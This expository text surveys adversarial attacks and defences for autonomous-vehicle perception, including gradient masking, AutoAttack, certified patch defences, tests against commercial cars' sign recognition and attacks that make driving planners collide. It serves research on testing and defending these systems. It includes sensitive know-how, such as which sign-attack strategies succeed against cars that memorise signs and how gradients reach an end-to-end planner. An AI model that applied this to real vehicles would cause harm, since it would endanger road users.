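In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR, a machine learning conference, whose designers claimed, without offering a proof, that they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues adapted a search to each of these, breaking six completely and one partly. The table shows three of the seven, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value.

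| Defence | What masks the gradient | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the adapted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Input values become yes-or-no digits | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | The gradient changes with each random draw | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model (CIFAR-10) | The gradient vanishes over a long chain of computations | 46% | 9% |

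Thermometer encoding is a real version of the rounding example. It replaces the value 0.66 with the digits 1111110000, which record whether the value exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The designers' own results suggested that their white-box attack was missing failures, because it left accuracy at 80% while failure inputs made on another network lowered it to 67%. Under the adapted search, the network was less accurate than one that used adversarial training without the encoding, which kept 47%. Athalye and colleagues explain that the encoded network had been trained against a weak search, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

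The two defences that did not mask their gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either.

### Checks on a failed search

Athalye and colleagues listed several signs of masking, and Carlini and colleagues included them in a longer checklist. Most of the checks compare two searches whose results must rank in a known order if both work properly.

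| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| A search with no limit on the change must always succeed | It could replace the stop sign with a yield sign |
| A black-box search must not beat a white-box one | A white-box searcher can also run every black-box search |
| Many gradient steps must not do worse than one | The extra steps should only raise the loss |
| A higher limit must not lower the success rate | It allows every change that the lower limit did |
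| Random sampling must not find failures that the gradient search misses | The gradient search has more information |
| Doubling the number of steps should change little | Otherwise the search stopped too early |

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies adversarial attacks to voting, reports a network that kept 16% accuracy under an iterative gradient search that could change every pixel by its full range. A search with that much freedom should have reduced accuracy to zero, and the paper attributes the remaining accuracy to gradient masking under the cross-entropy loss.

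Two of the LiDAR results from Gkillas and colleagues also fail these checks. PGD damaged LENet less than Square Attack did, and SECOND kept more of its precision under a higher limit than under a lower one. Neither result shows whether the cause was a masked gradient or a poorly tuned search.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining the results of several searches input by input. Suppose two searches each defeat a model on 40 of 100 images. The model's accuracy against both searches is 60% if they defeat it on the same images, but 20% if there is no overlap. Reporting either search alone would give 60% in both cases.

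A model can pass every check and still have failures that nobody has found. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives a recent example of such checks. Its attacks grew stronger with more steps and higher limits, and Square Attack, a black-box search, left the highest accuracy of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Both results are expected without masking, but they cannot rule out a failure that all four searches miss.

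### AutoAttack and adapted searches

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack because researchers often tested their own defences with badly tuned searches. It combines four searches that tend to fail for different reasons:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, run against nine target labels.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that makes the model fail, also run against nine target labels.
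- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

Each run of the first three takes 100 steps, so an image that resists every attack requires 1,900 gradient steps in addition to the queries. Auto-PGD adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with steps of twice the limit and checks progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best input so far.

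The untargeted form of the new loss is

$$-\frac{Z_y-\max_{i\ne y}Z_i}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}}$$

where $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies the top and bottom equally, so the loss stays the same.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Averaged over 43 models, the best version of ordinary PGD left 54.84% accuracy with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. Auto-PGD left 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with the new loss. Mądry and colleagues had seen no such advantage for the margin loss, but they had compared the losses on only two networks.

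Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim that it finds every failure.

Researchers disagree about how far such testing can be automated. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences whose designers had already tried to test them with adapted attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptation cannot be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles an attack for each defence from reusable parts of earlier ones. It found 3.0% to 50.8% more failures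 than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences, and did about as well or better on the rest. The program automates much of the work, but it can only recombine existing techniques. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) calls AutoAttack the de facto gold standard, yet presents a new attack designed for a single family of defences.

Adapted searches can also support a defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress an image before a model classifies it. One defence withstood attacks that used gradients computed through the compression, but failed against black-box attacks and BPDA. Two others, which produce more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy under the same adapted attacks.

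### What adversarial training optimises

Adversarial training chooses the weights that minimise the highest loss in the perturbation set. For the linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. If $m(x)$ is the margin by which the classifier gets an unaltered image right, the worst allowed change lowers it by $\delta\sum_i|w_i|$. With a loss $\ell$ that falls as the margin grows, training therefore solves

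$$\min_{w,b}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\Big(m(x)-\delta\sum_i|w_i|\Big)\Big]$$

The original classifier has a margin of 0.5, and an allowed change can reduce it by 0.92, so the classifier fails. Another classifier might use only 1,000 of the inputs, about a third, with weights of the same size. Its margin on the unaltered image would be smaller, at 0.4, because it uses less of the evidence. But allowed changes could reduce that margin by at most 0.3, so none could make the classifier fail. The same trade-off can reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary images.

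Deep networks have no such formula, so training uses PGD to approximate the maximum. Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much computation as an ordinary training step. With the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, each weight update takes eight pairs of passes instead of one, so training that normally takes a day would take about eight. With 40 steps, it would take about 41 days.

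Adversarial training with a search that uses less compute can make the search fail instead of making the model robust, because training lowers the loss only on the inputs that the search finds. Carlini and colleagues note that weak adversarial training can produce a model that resists FGSM only because its gradient is masked. They therefore advise against testing a model only with the attack used to train it.

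Even with a strong search, adversarial training protects a model mainly against the perturbation set used in training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that this protection doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack, and that adversarial training scales poorly to large models.

### Retraining LiDAR detectors

In *ScAR*, Lu and Radha (2023) noticed that most objects in the usual driving datasets are close to the average size, and retrained LiDAR detectors to resist changes in object size. Their simplest attack makes every object 20% larger and needs no information about the detector. The table gives average precision on KITTI before and after retraining.

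| Detector | Original scans, before | Enlarged objects, before | Original scans, after | Enlarged objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 73.76 | 26.81 | 72.89 | 72.40 |
| SECOND | 74.97 | 19.42 | 75.52 | 75.60 |
| Part-A² | 76.86 | 25.69 | 76.07 | 75.58 |

As with the rooftop objects, the detector may score low even when it finds the cars, because Lu and Radha also required an overlap of at least 0.7, here in three dimensions. If a car grows by 20% in length, width and height, a detector that finds it but assumes its usual size fails, because even a perfectly centred box of the old size has an overlap of only $1/1.2^3\approx0.58$.

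ScAR rescales the training objects so that all sizes within a chosen range are equally common. It never searches for inputs on which the detector fails, so strictly speaking it is not adversarial training. It needs much less computation than PGD, and it worked because scale is the only parameter in the perturbation set.

The protection weakened outside the chosen range. When Lu and Radha shrank every object by 40%, SECOND detected 0.14% of them if it had been trained on sizes within 20% of the average, and 49.13% if it had been trained on sizes within 40%. They tested only changes of scale, so the results don't cover moved points or objects on a car's roof. Chandorkar and colleagues found newer detectors no more robust than older ones, and argue that benchmarks should measure robustness as well as accuracy.

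### Defences tested with attacks on other models

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) used text to help train sign classifiers. A vision-language model described each type of sign, for instance as "an octagonal red sign", and a text encoder turned the descriptions and the signs' names into lists of numbers. One extra loss pulled the classifier's features for an image towards the description of the correct sign, and another taught it which signs have similar names. The training used no failure inputs, and the finished classifier is an ordinary network without the text components.

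The method, called LAMDA, improved accuracy under simulated shadows, unusual light and RP2 patches, on four networks and two datasets. The largest gain under shadows was for ResNet-18 on GTSRB, from 61.4% to 73.9%. The text's content mattered, since training with irrelevant text lowered that network's accuracy under shadows by 6.4 percentage points.

For a physical test, the researchers attached two printed bars to a "speed limit 35" sign, covering about 19% of its surface. They photographed it from four distances between 76 and 458 cm and ran four networks on each photograph. Ordinary training gave 6 correct answers out of 16, and LAMDA gave 12. The 16 answers are not independent, because they share one sign, one pattern and four photographs.

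It is also unclear what the improvement means. The main tests used attacks created on two fixed networks, GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, and transferred to the networks under test. LAMDA may have made the classifiers more robust, or it may have changed their features enough that patches made for other networks no longer suit them. In the second case, a patch optimised on the LAMDA network itself could work as well as ever. The paper leaves attacks that use the network's own gradients for future work. Testing them would be straightforward, because the finished classifier has no added step that blocks the gradient.

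*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) describes a method that flags an image as a possible attack when an object detector and a segmentation model, which outlines each object, disagree about it. Each attack targeted one model with 40 steps of PGD. An attack on one version of Faster R-CNN reduced its mean average precision from 30.2 to 0.18 and that of a related segmentation model from 19.8 to 1.5. Both models failed, but they reported different false objects, so their disagreement revealed the attack. The best reported detection score was 99.9%, the probability that an altered image shows more disagreement than an unaltered one. This score doesn't cover a search that attacks both models together and favors images on which they make the same mistake.

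### Proof instead of search

Every search gives only an upper limit on a model's accuracy under the worst allowed changes, because a better search might find more failures. A certified defence proves for a particular input that no change in the perturbation set can make the output wrong. The share of test inputs for which this proof succeeds, called certified accuracy, is a lower limit.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to GTSRB. PatchCleanser assumes that an attacker places one square patch of limited size anywhere on the image, with any content. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the patch is 5 by 5 pixels, or 2.4% of the image. The method uses 36 square masks of 9 by 9 pixels, arranged in a grid at intervals of 5 pixels. The masks overlap so that at least one completely covers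 the patch, wherever it is placed.

To certify an image, the method covers the unaltered version with every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself, which makes $36\times37/2=666$ versions. If the classifier labels all of them correctly, no allowed patch can change the final answer. Suppose an attacker adds a patch, and let $A$ be a mask that covers it. Because $A$ hides the patch, the classifier gives the correct label with $A$ alone or with $A$ and any other mask.

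$A$ is unknown at test time, so the method first applies each mask alone. If all 36 labels agree, they must be correct, because $A$'s label is. If they disagree, the method takes each mask whose label differs from the most common one and adds every second mask in turn. It accepts the mask's label only if the label never changes. A wrong label cannot pass this test, because adding $A$ restores the correct one. If the correct label is in the minority, $A$ passes the test and the method returns its label. Otherwise no minority label passes, and the method returns the most common label, which is correct.

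Traffic signs are difficult for this method because one mask can hide the number or symbol that distinguishes them. On a small, normally trained convolutional network, a mask at the border caused errors on about 3% of images, but the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. The method certified none of the 651 speed limit signs in the test. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on images covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre.

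| Classifier and training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy with defence, no patch | Accuracy with defence, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 1.7% | 93.8% | 72.8% |
| Small network, masked | 53.5% | 93.2% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 4.8% | 96.1% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, masked | 60.0% | 93.7% | 85.7% |

For ResNet-50 with masked training, accuracy against the worst allowed patches is between 60.0% and 85.7% on these images. The upper figure is probably too high, because Saxena and colleagues optimised the patches against the undefended classifier and at random positions. An attack adapted to the masks could lower the measured accuracy, but not below 60.0%.

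The guarantee covers only the assumed kind of patch. The LAMDA test falls outside it because the test used two bars and they covered 19% of the sign. A ring along the edge, like the one Ji and colleagues used, also falls outside it. Saxena and colleagues tested 2,000 of the 12,630 test images, trained each model once and used only digital patches.

Other kinds of proof also have limits. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, usually gives guarantees only for changes so small that a person would miss larger ones too. Carlini and colleagues add that most proofs cover only the specific inputs they were run on. PatchCleanser's certificate requires an unaltered image and its correct label. A car on the road has neither, so its software cannot tell whether the method could have certified the sign ahead.

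## From a wrong output to a failure of the vehicle

A sign classifier that outputs "speed limit 45" for one frame of a stop sign has failed, but the car may never act on that output. Driving software usually combines many frames into beliefs about the road, for example that there is a stop sign 30 metres ahead, and a planner uses these beliefs to choose the car's path. A belief can therefore be correct despite a wrong output on one frame, and the car can still drive safely even if a belief is wrong for several seconds.

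*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) tested planners with a tracker that drops a vehicle only after a second without a detection. At 20 frames per second, the detector could miss a car in 19 frames in a row, and the planner would still receive an estimated position for it, based on its last known speed. Longer errors do reach the planner, as when Delecki and colleagues' system lost vehicles in simulated rain. Even then, the autonomous vehicle may drive safely. For example, a planner will usually choose the same path whether or not it receives the position of a car parked in a side street.

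### Tests on commercial cars

Most studies of altered traffic signs count wrong outputs frame by frame. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested such signs on four commercial car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They list five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but do not reveal which four they tested. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both.

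The cars' software is closed, so the attacks had to transfer from other models. Wang and colleagues chose RP2 and the later SIB and FTE, the three published sign-hiding methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt all three. Using two surrogate detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, they optimised patches for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Five pairings of car and sign, three methods and two surrogates made 30 combinations.

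For each combination, Wang and colleagues drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres away. Commercial cars don't show their detections frame by frame, so the researchers watched the sign display inside the car. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the display did not show the sign before the car passed it. These cars show a new speed limit only once it applies, so an attack on a speed limit sign succeeded if the limit did not appear as the car passed the sign.

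| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two combinations that worked hid the stop sign in all three runs, both times from the car that recognises both kinds of sign. The same methods did not hide the speed limit sign from that car. The other 28 combinations never worked. The original success rates predicted these results poorly, since the method with the highest rate failed on every car.

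Three runs per combination is a small number, since a patch that works on 40% of drives would fail all three about 22% of the time. Wang and colleagues think more runs would be unlikely to change the results, because each drive gives the software many chances to detect the sign and the outcome never varied between runs. The low speed made the test harder for the attacks. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the software had much longer than usual to recognise the sign.

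Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the commercial sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is closer to an upper limit, because it includes all sales of the five candidate brands, while they tested only one model from each of four brands. The success rates also describe only the display, and a driver who sees the stop sign can still brake when the display is blank.

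### Signs that the car remembers

Wang and colleagues investigated why the attacks did so badly. They parked each car in front of a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign after 60 seconds, in every run. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within 3 seconds. They call the design spatial memorisation, in which the software stores the type and location of a sign until the car has passed it, however long that takes.

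Eykholt and colleagues had expected a vehicle to take a majority vote over several frames. In the three cars with spatial memorisation, one brief detection is enough for the car to store a sign. A false sign therefore only has to work briefly, while a patch that hides a real sign has to work during the whole approach.

A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose a sign is in view for two seconds and the software needs a tenth of a second to detect and memorise it, which gives it 20 separate moments. One patch hides a real sign with a probability of 90% at each moment, and another makes the software see a false sign with a probability of 10% at each moment. If the moments are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are

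$$\text{hiding: } 0.9^{20}\approx 12\% \qquad\qquad \text{false sign: } 1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%$$

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for false signs ("appearing attacks"). Let $d$ be the distance over which a model normally detects the sign, $v$ the car's speed and $t$ the time the software needs to memorise a sign. The approach then contains $d/(vt)$ moments. If researchers measure the attack's success rate $f_i$ in each of $n$ equal distance ranges, the measures are

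$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Both formulas assume that moments are independent, which is unrealistic because successive frames show the same patch in nearly the same light and at nearly the same angle. If the 20 moments in the example formed four groups of five that always succeed or fail together, hiding would succeed 66% of the time and the false sign 34%. If all 20 succeeded or failed together, the rates would be 90% and 10%, the same as for a single moment.

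The measures also depend heavily on $t$. The tests with parked cars showed that one second is enough to memorise a sign, but did not establish the minimum time. For a patch that hides the sign 90% of the time at every distance, over 30 metres at 30 mph, SysHA is 79% if $t$ is one second and 0.9% if $t$ is a twentieth of a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over this range of $t$ and over three speeds, so their percentages are only rough.

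They applied SysHA to printed stop sign patches that they had optimised with white-box access to a detector and measured outdoors.

| Method | Highest rate in any range | Lowest rate in any range | Average, 0 to 30 m | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 100% (25–30 m) | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 100% (20–30 m) | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 88.9% (0–5 m) | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

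RP2 and FTE fell to 6.6% or less even though the search had access to the detector's own gradient. This conclusion doesn't depend entirely on assuming that frames are independent. If one clear frame is enough to memorise a sign, a patch cannot hide the sign for a whole approach more often than it hides it in the range where it works least well. Even if the frames are dependent, this limits RP2 to 10.0% of approaches and FTE to 3.1%, but SIB could still succeed on up to 56.6%.

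On six other detectors, the three methods' average success rate was 39.1% per frame but 12.6% under SysHA, much closer to the 6.67% on the commercial cars. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that memorisation is a major reason the attacks did poorly on the cars. But the one car that did not memorise signs resisted all six attacks on it, and the only car that any attack fooled did memorise them. Memorisation therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the patches may have transferred poorly to the cars' models.

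Memorisation can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. With white-box access, SIB's hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames as its false sign, but the hiding attack's SysHA was 45.1%, while the false sign's SysAA was 87.6%. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the commercial cars, so nobody has checked whether the predicted reversal occurs on them.

### Collisions despite good perception scores

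Sadeghi and colleagues worked backwards from unsafe driving. They looked for perception errors that make a planner crash and yet score as well as possible on the usual measures of a detector's quality. Let $e$ be a sequence of perception errors, $m(e)$ the detector's score with those errors, and $r(e)$ the closest distance between the car and any other vehicle, defined so that it is negative after a collision. The search solves

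$$\max_{e}\ m(e)\quad\text{such that}\quad r(e)<0$$

The errors could shift a vehicle's position, rotate it or remove it from the planner's input. The search began by removing one vehicle at a time for a whole simulated drive. If this caused a collision, the search repeatedly halved the time the vehicle was missing to find the shortest gap that still caused one. It then randomly replaced some of the missing detections with slightly misplaced ones and kept each change that raised the score without preventing the collision. The method resembles the Boundary Attack on image classifiers and needs no gradients.

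The tests covered two planners and five scenarios in CARLA. The study's main measure was the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in position, heading and other properties, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Scenario | Missed detections | Mean position error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn across traffic | 1 of 390 | 6 cm | 0.98 |
| Right turn | 27 of 627 | 2 cm | 0.97 |
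| Overtaking a stationary car | 22 of 728 | 10 cm | 0.96 |
| Following a car that overtakes another | 67 of 682 | 0 cm | 0.94 |
| Following a car in the same lane | 148 of 475 | 6 cm | 0.81 |

Most of these scores were better than 99% of those that a modern detector achieved on real scenes from nuScenes. The score averages over all vehicles and frames, but the search concentrated its errors in the frames when the car was close to the vehicle it would hit. In some cases, it shifted that vehicle's detected position a little further in each frame, which made the tracker estimate its movement incorrectly. In the simplest scenario, following one car in the same lane, a collision required many more missed detections.

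Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues adjusted the driving system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical detector errors per scenario. A hundred samples without a collision can rule out only failure rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. The failures seem to occupy small regions, because randomly changing the errors soon stopped them from causing a collision. The researchers inserted the errors directly into the planner's input, so they did not show that any image or LiDAR scan would make a detector produce those errors. The other vehicles followed recorded paths and could not react, though this made little difference in these scenarios.

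### Simulating the sensor as well

Two searches simulate the LiDAR scan and run the whole driving system on it, so errors don't have to be inserted by hand. *AdvSim* (2021) changes the paths of other vehicles within physical limits and updates the scan to match. If one vehicle now blocks the view of another, the detector has to handle that before the planner can respond. *Adv3D* (2023) changes the shapes of other vehicles through a small number of parameters that keep them realistic, and simulates new scans as the tested car moves. Shapes found this way disrupted driving much more than shapes found without letting the car respond. When the car brakes or swerves because of an error, it sees the next scene from a different position, which can correct the error or make it worse.

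*Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) presents general software for such tests. It connects CARLA to a traffic simulator and a simulator of radio messages between vehicles. A single configuration file sets up a scenario and an attack. The attack can move, remove or add LiDAR points, falsify a vehicle's satellite position, or send messages from vehicles that don't exist. Researchers can connect their own driving software through ROS 2, a widely used system for passing data between the parts of a robot.

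The published evaluation covers only the LiDAR detector SECOND, on five minutes of simulated driving. SECOND kept 73.20% of its mean average precision when PGD moved points by up to 10 cm, 91.77% when the attack removed 1% of the points, and 78.46% when it added 300 points. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues do not report whether the vehicle collided, braked or changed path. Losing a quarter of this score could come from missing distant parked cars or from missing the car directly ahead, and the planner would respond very differently to each.

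### A gradient from the image to the planned path

A search for unsafe driving would ideally follow the gradient of the driving outcome with respect to the image. In a system with separate modules, thresholds like Apollo's, the tracker, and the planner's rules can each block that gradient. An end-to-end planner uses a single trained network to compute the path from the camera images, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of the path with respect to the pixels.

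One obstacle can remain at the end. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four planners that score a fixed set of candidate paths and choose the one with the highest score. DiffusionDrive starts from 20 candidates, which it refines before scoring, and three versions of a planner called GTRS have between 4,096 and 16,384. A small change to the image alters the scores but usually not the choice, so the chosen path has a gradient of zero. Bouzidi and colleagues replaced the choice with a weighted average of all candidates. If candidate $\tau_v$ has the score $\ell_v$, the average path is

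$$\hat\tau=\sum_v \frac{e^{\beta\ell_v}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\ell_j}}\,\tau_v$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the highest score. Suppose one candidate goes straight on with a score of 1.0 and another ends 2 metres to the left with a score of 0.8. With $\beta=1$, the average path ends 0.90 metres to the left. If a change to the image raises the second score to 0.9, the average path ends 0.95 metres to the left, while the real planner still goes straight on. The average therefore tells the search that the change helped. Once the second score exceeds the first, the real planner switches to the path on the left. The search uses the average only to find a direction, and the researchers test the altered image on the unmodified planner.

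The DERAIL method maximises a weighted sum of three quantities: how far the planned path runs straight ahead, how far it drifts sideways, and how abruptly the speed changes. All three are computed from the planner's own output, so the method does not require the correct path. These aims partly conflict, and leaving out the term for abrupt speed changes raised the collision rate on three of the four planners.

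The digital attack ran 20 steps of PGD on the front camera image, changed each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels, and left the two side camera images unaltered. The NAVSIM benchmark simulates a car that follows the planned path and counts the collisions the car causes. The table compares DERAIL with two other searches under the same limit. One changes the planner's internal image features as much as possible, and the other raises the training loss.

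| Planner | Collisions, unaltered | Changed features | Raised training loss | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 16.0% | 29.8% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 11.2% | 30.7% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 25.8% |

(The paper's conclusion gives the highest collision rate as 60.4%, but in its results that figure is the share of cases in which GTRS-DP left the road.)

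Changing the internal features did not raise DiffusionDrive's collision rate, and on GTRS-Dense the rate fell. A search can therefore disturb what a network computes about a scene without making it drive dangerously. Bouzidi and colleagues also compared gradients on two recorded drives. DERAIL's gradient had an average cosine of 0.35 and 0.50 with the gradient of a separate collision loss, while the gradient of a method based on the training loss was almost at right angles to the collision gradient. The choice of loss therefore mattered as much here as access to the gradient.

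In the benchmark, the planner makes one plan per scene and can't correct it with a new image. In traffic, an attacker would have to keep altering the camera feed, because a later plan might otherwise avoid the collision.

### Patches and a random control

Bouzidi and colleagues also tested what they call physical patches, although they used software to paste them onto cars in recorded images. Each patch covered half the width and half the height of the nearest suitable car, 5 to 10 metres away. They optimised one patch for each recorded drive and tested it on the same drive, which probably makes the patches look more effective than they would be on other drives. As a control, they pasted on randomly textured patches in the same way.

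| Planner | Collisions, no patch | Random patch | DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

Random patches hardly changed these averages, so the extra collisions with DERAIL patches came from the optimised pattern rather than from covering part of a car. DERAIL patches had a large effect only on DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug. They barely affected GTRS-DP, which had the highest collision rate under the digital attack. The planners therefore ranked differently under the two perturbation sets, even with the same loss and full access to the gradient.

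The study's attack success rate obscures this result because it counts even a slight drop in a drive's benchmark score as a success. By that definition, random patches succeeded on 42% to 55% of drives and DERAIL patches on 51% to 69%. The paper also states that random patches left collision rates unchanged on one drive it describes in detail, but its figures show a rise from 16.7% to 25.0% for DiffusionDrive. All the collision rates for that drive are multiples of one twelfth, so the rise may reflect a single extra collision.

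An attacker without the planner's weights would have had much less success. Digital changes optimised on DiffusionDrive had almost no effect on the GTRS planners, and vice versa, because the two families process images with different networks and at different resolutions. Changes transferred only weakly even between the versions of GTRS.

None of the four planners checks the chosen path for collisions before the car follows it. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend adding a check based on geometry and the car's physical limits, which would reject a path through another vehicle whatever its score. The check would need the positions of other vehicles, and if those came from the same cameras the planner uses, an attacker could try to mislead both the planner and the check.

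## Worst-case failures and likely failures

If one in every billion inputs in a perturbation set makes a perception model fail, a tester who draws inputs at random would need about a billion draws on average to find one, while a gradient search may find one in its first step. The linear stop sign classifier is an example. Suppose it classifies an image correctly by a margin of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and each of the 3,072 input values changes by 0.03, up or down at random. The score then shifts with a standard deviation of about 0.017, so a failure requires a shift of six standard deviations, which happens about once in a billion tries. With changes of the same size, FGSM lowers the score by 0.92, about nine times the margin.

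Random draws show what share of the perturbation set fails. The gradient search hardly depends on this share, because it only needs a slope that leads to a failure. If the failures were isolated, with no slope leading to them, the gradient would be of little use.

An attacker chooses the input and needs only one failure, so rarity offers no protection. A regulator who wants to know how often cars will misread signs in ordinary traffic needs a failure rate. At 20 frames per second, a camera records 72,000 frames an hour, so if one frame in a billion failed, a car would have a failing frame about once every 13,900 hours of driving. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would have about seven a day, though a tracker would usually make up for a single bad frame. A tester would need about three billion random draws without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is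 below one in a billion. A developer can use both kinds of result, because a failure found by any method needs repair and its probability helps determine how urgent the repair is.

The probability of failure on the road can differ from the share of the perturbation set that makes a model fail, because real disturbances aren't spread evenly over the set. A model that fails on only a billionth of the set may still fail every clear evening if that billionth includes the pattern of light that a low sun casts on a sign.

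*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* reports how rare failures can be in simulation. When both vehicles approached the intersection from the south, 707.2 million random simulations produced 1,028 collisions, or about 1.5 per million. After about 16 hours of training, the diffusion model proposed sensor errors that led to a collision in 21.34% of cases. Collisions were more common when the other vehicle came from the north, and the gain there was much smaller, from 0.08% to 0.48%. The researchers chose a noise level that would produce enough collisions to study, so none of these rates describes a real sensor.

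### A reward for likely failures

Of the three tasks of safety validation, adaptive stress testing (AST) addresses the second, finding the most likely failure. Engineers first applied it to a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to cars. A simulator runs the system step by step, and at each step an adversary chooses a disturbance $a$, such as an error in the measured position of a pedestrian. The adversary improves by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. In its basic form, the reward is

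$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the system has failed}\\ \log p(a) & \text{if the run continues}\\ -\alpha & \text{if the run ends without a failure}\end{cases}$$

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the disturbances are independent, the failing sequence with the highest total reward is also the most probable one. Without the large penalty $\alpha$, the adversary would earn the most reward by not disturbing the system. Koren and colleagues also made the penalty grow with the final distance between car and pedestrian, so a near miss scores better than a wide one. The method needs only the outcome of each run and the probability of each disturbance, not a gradient of the system under test.

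Small changes to the reward can change which failure the search finds. Suppose each error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a collision results from either a single error of 3 or three successive errors of 1. An error of size $a$ lowers the log-probability by $a^2/2$, so the single error lowers it by 4.5 and the three small ones lower it by 1.5 in total. The three small errors are thus about 20 times as likely. Koren and colleagues replaced the log-probability with $-\log(1+M)$, where $M$ is the distance from the average disturbance in standard deviations. This term lowers the reward by 1.39 for the single error and by 2.08 for the three small ones, so the search would select the single error even though it is less likely. The later studies of rain and trucks used the log-probability again.

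### Rain in LiDAR scans

Delecki and colleagues used AST to test LiDAR perception in simulated rain on 123 nuScenes scenes. At each time step, the adversary picked a random seed for the rain model, which determined where the simulated drops removed, shifted or scattered points. A tree search tried up to 2,000 sequences of seeds per scene, trying more of them in branches that had scored well. Random sampling had the same number of tries.

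| Search | Scenes with a failure | Points removed from the affected vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, heavy rain | 25.1% | 0.05% |
| AST, heavy rain | 51.2% | 0.04% |
| Deletion of critical points | 69.1% | 8.1% |

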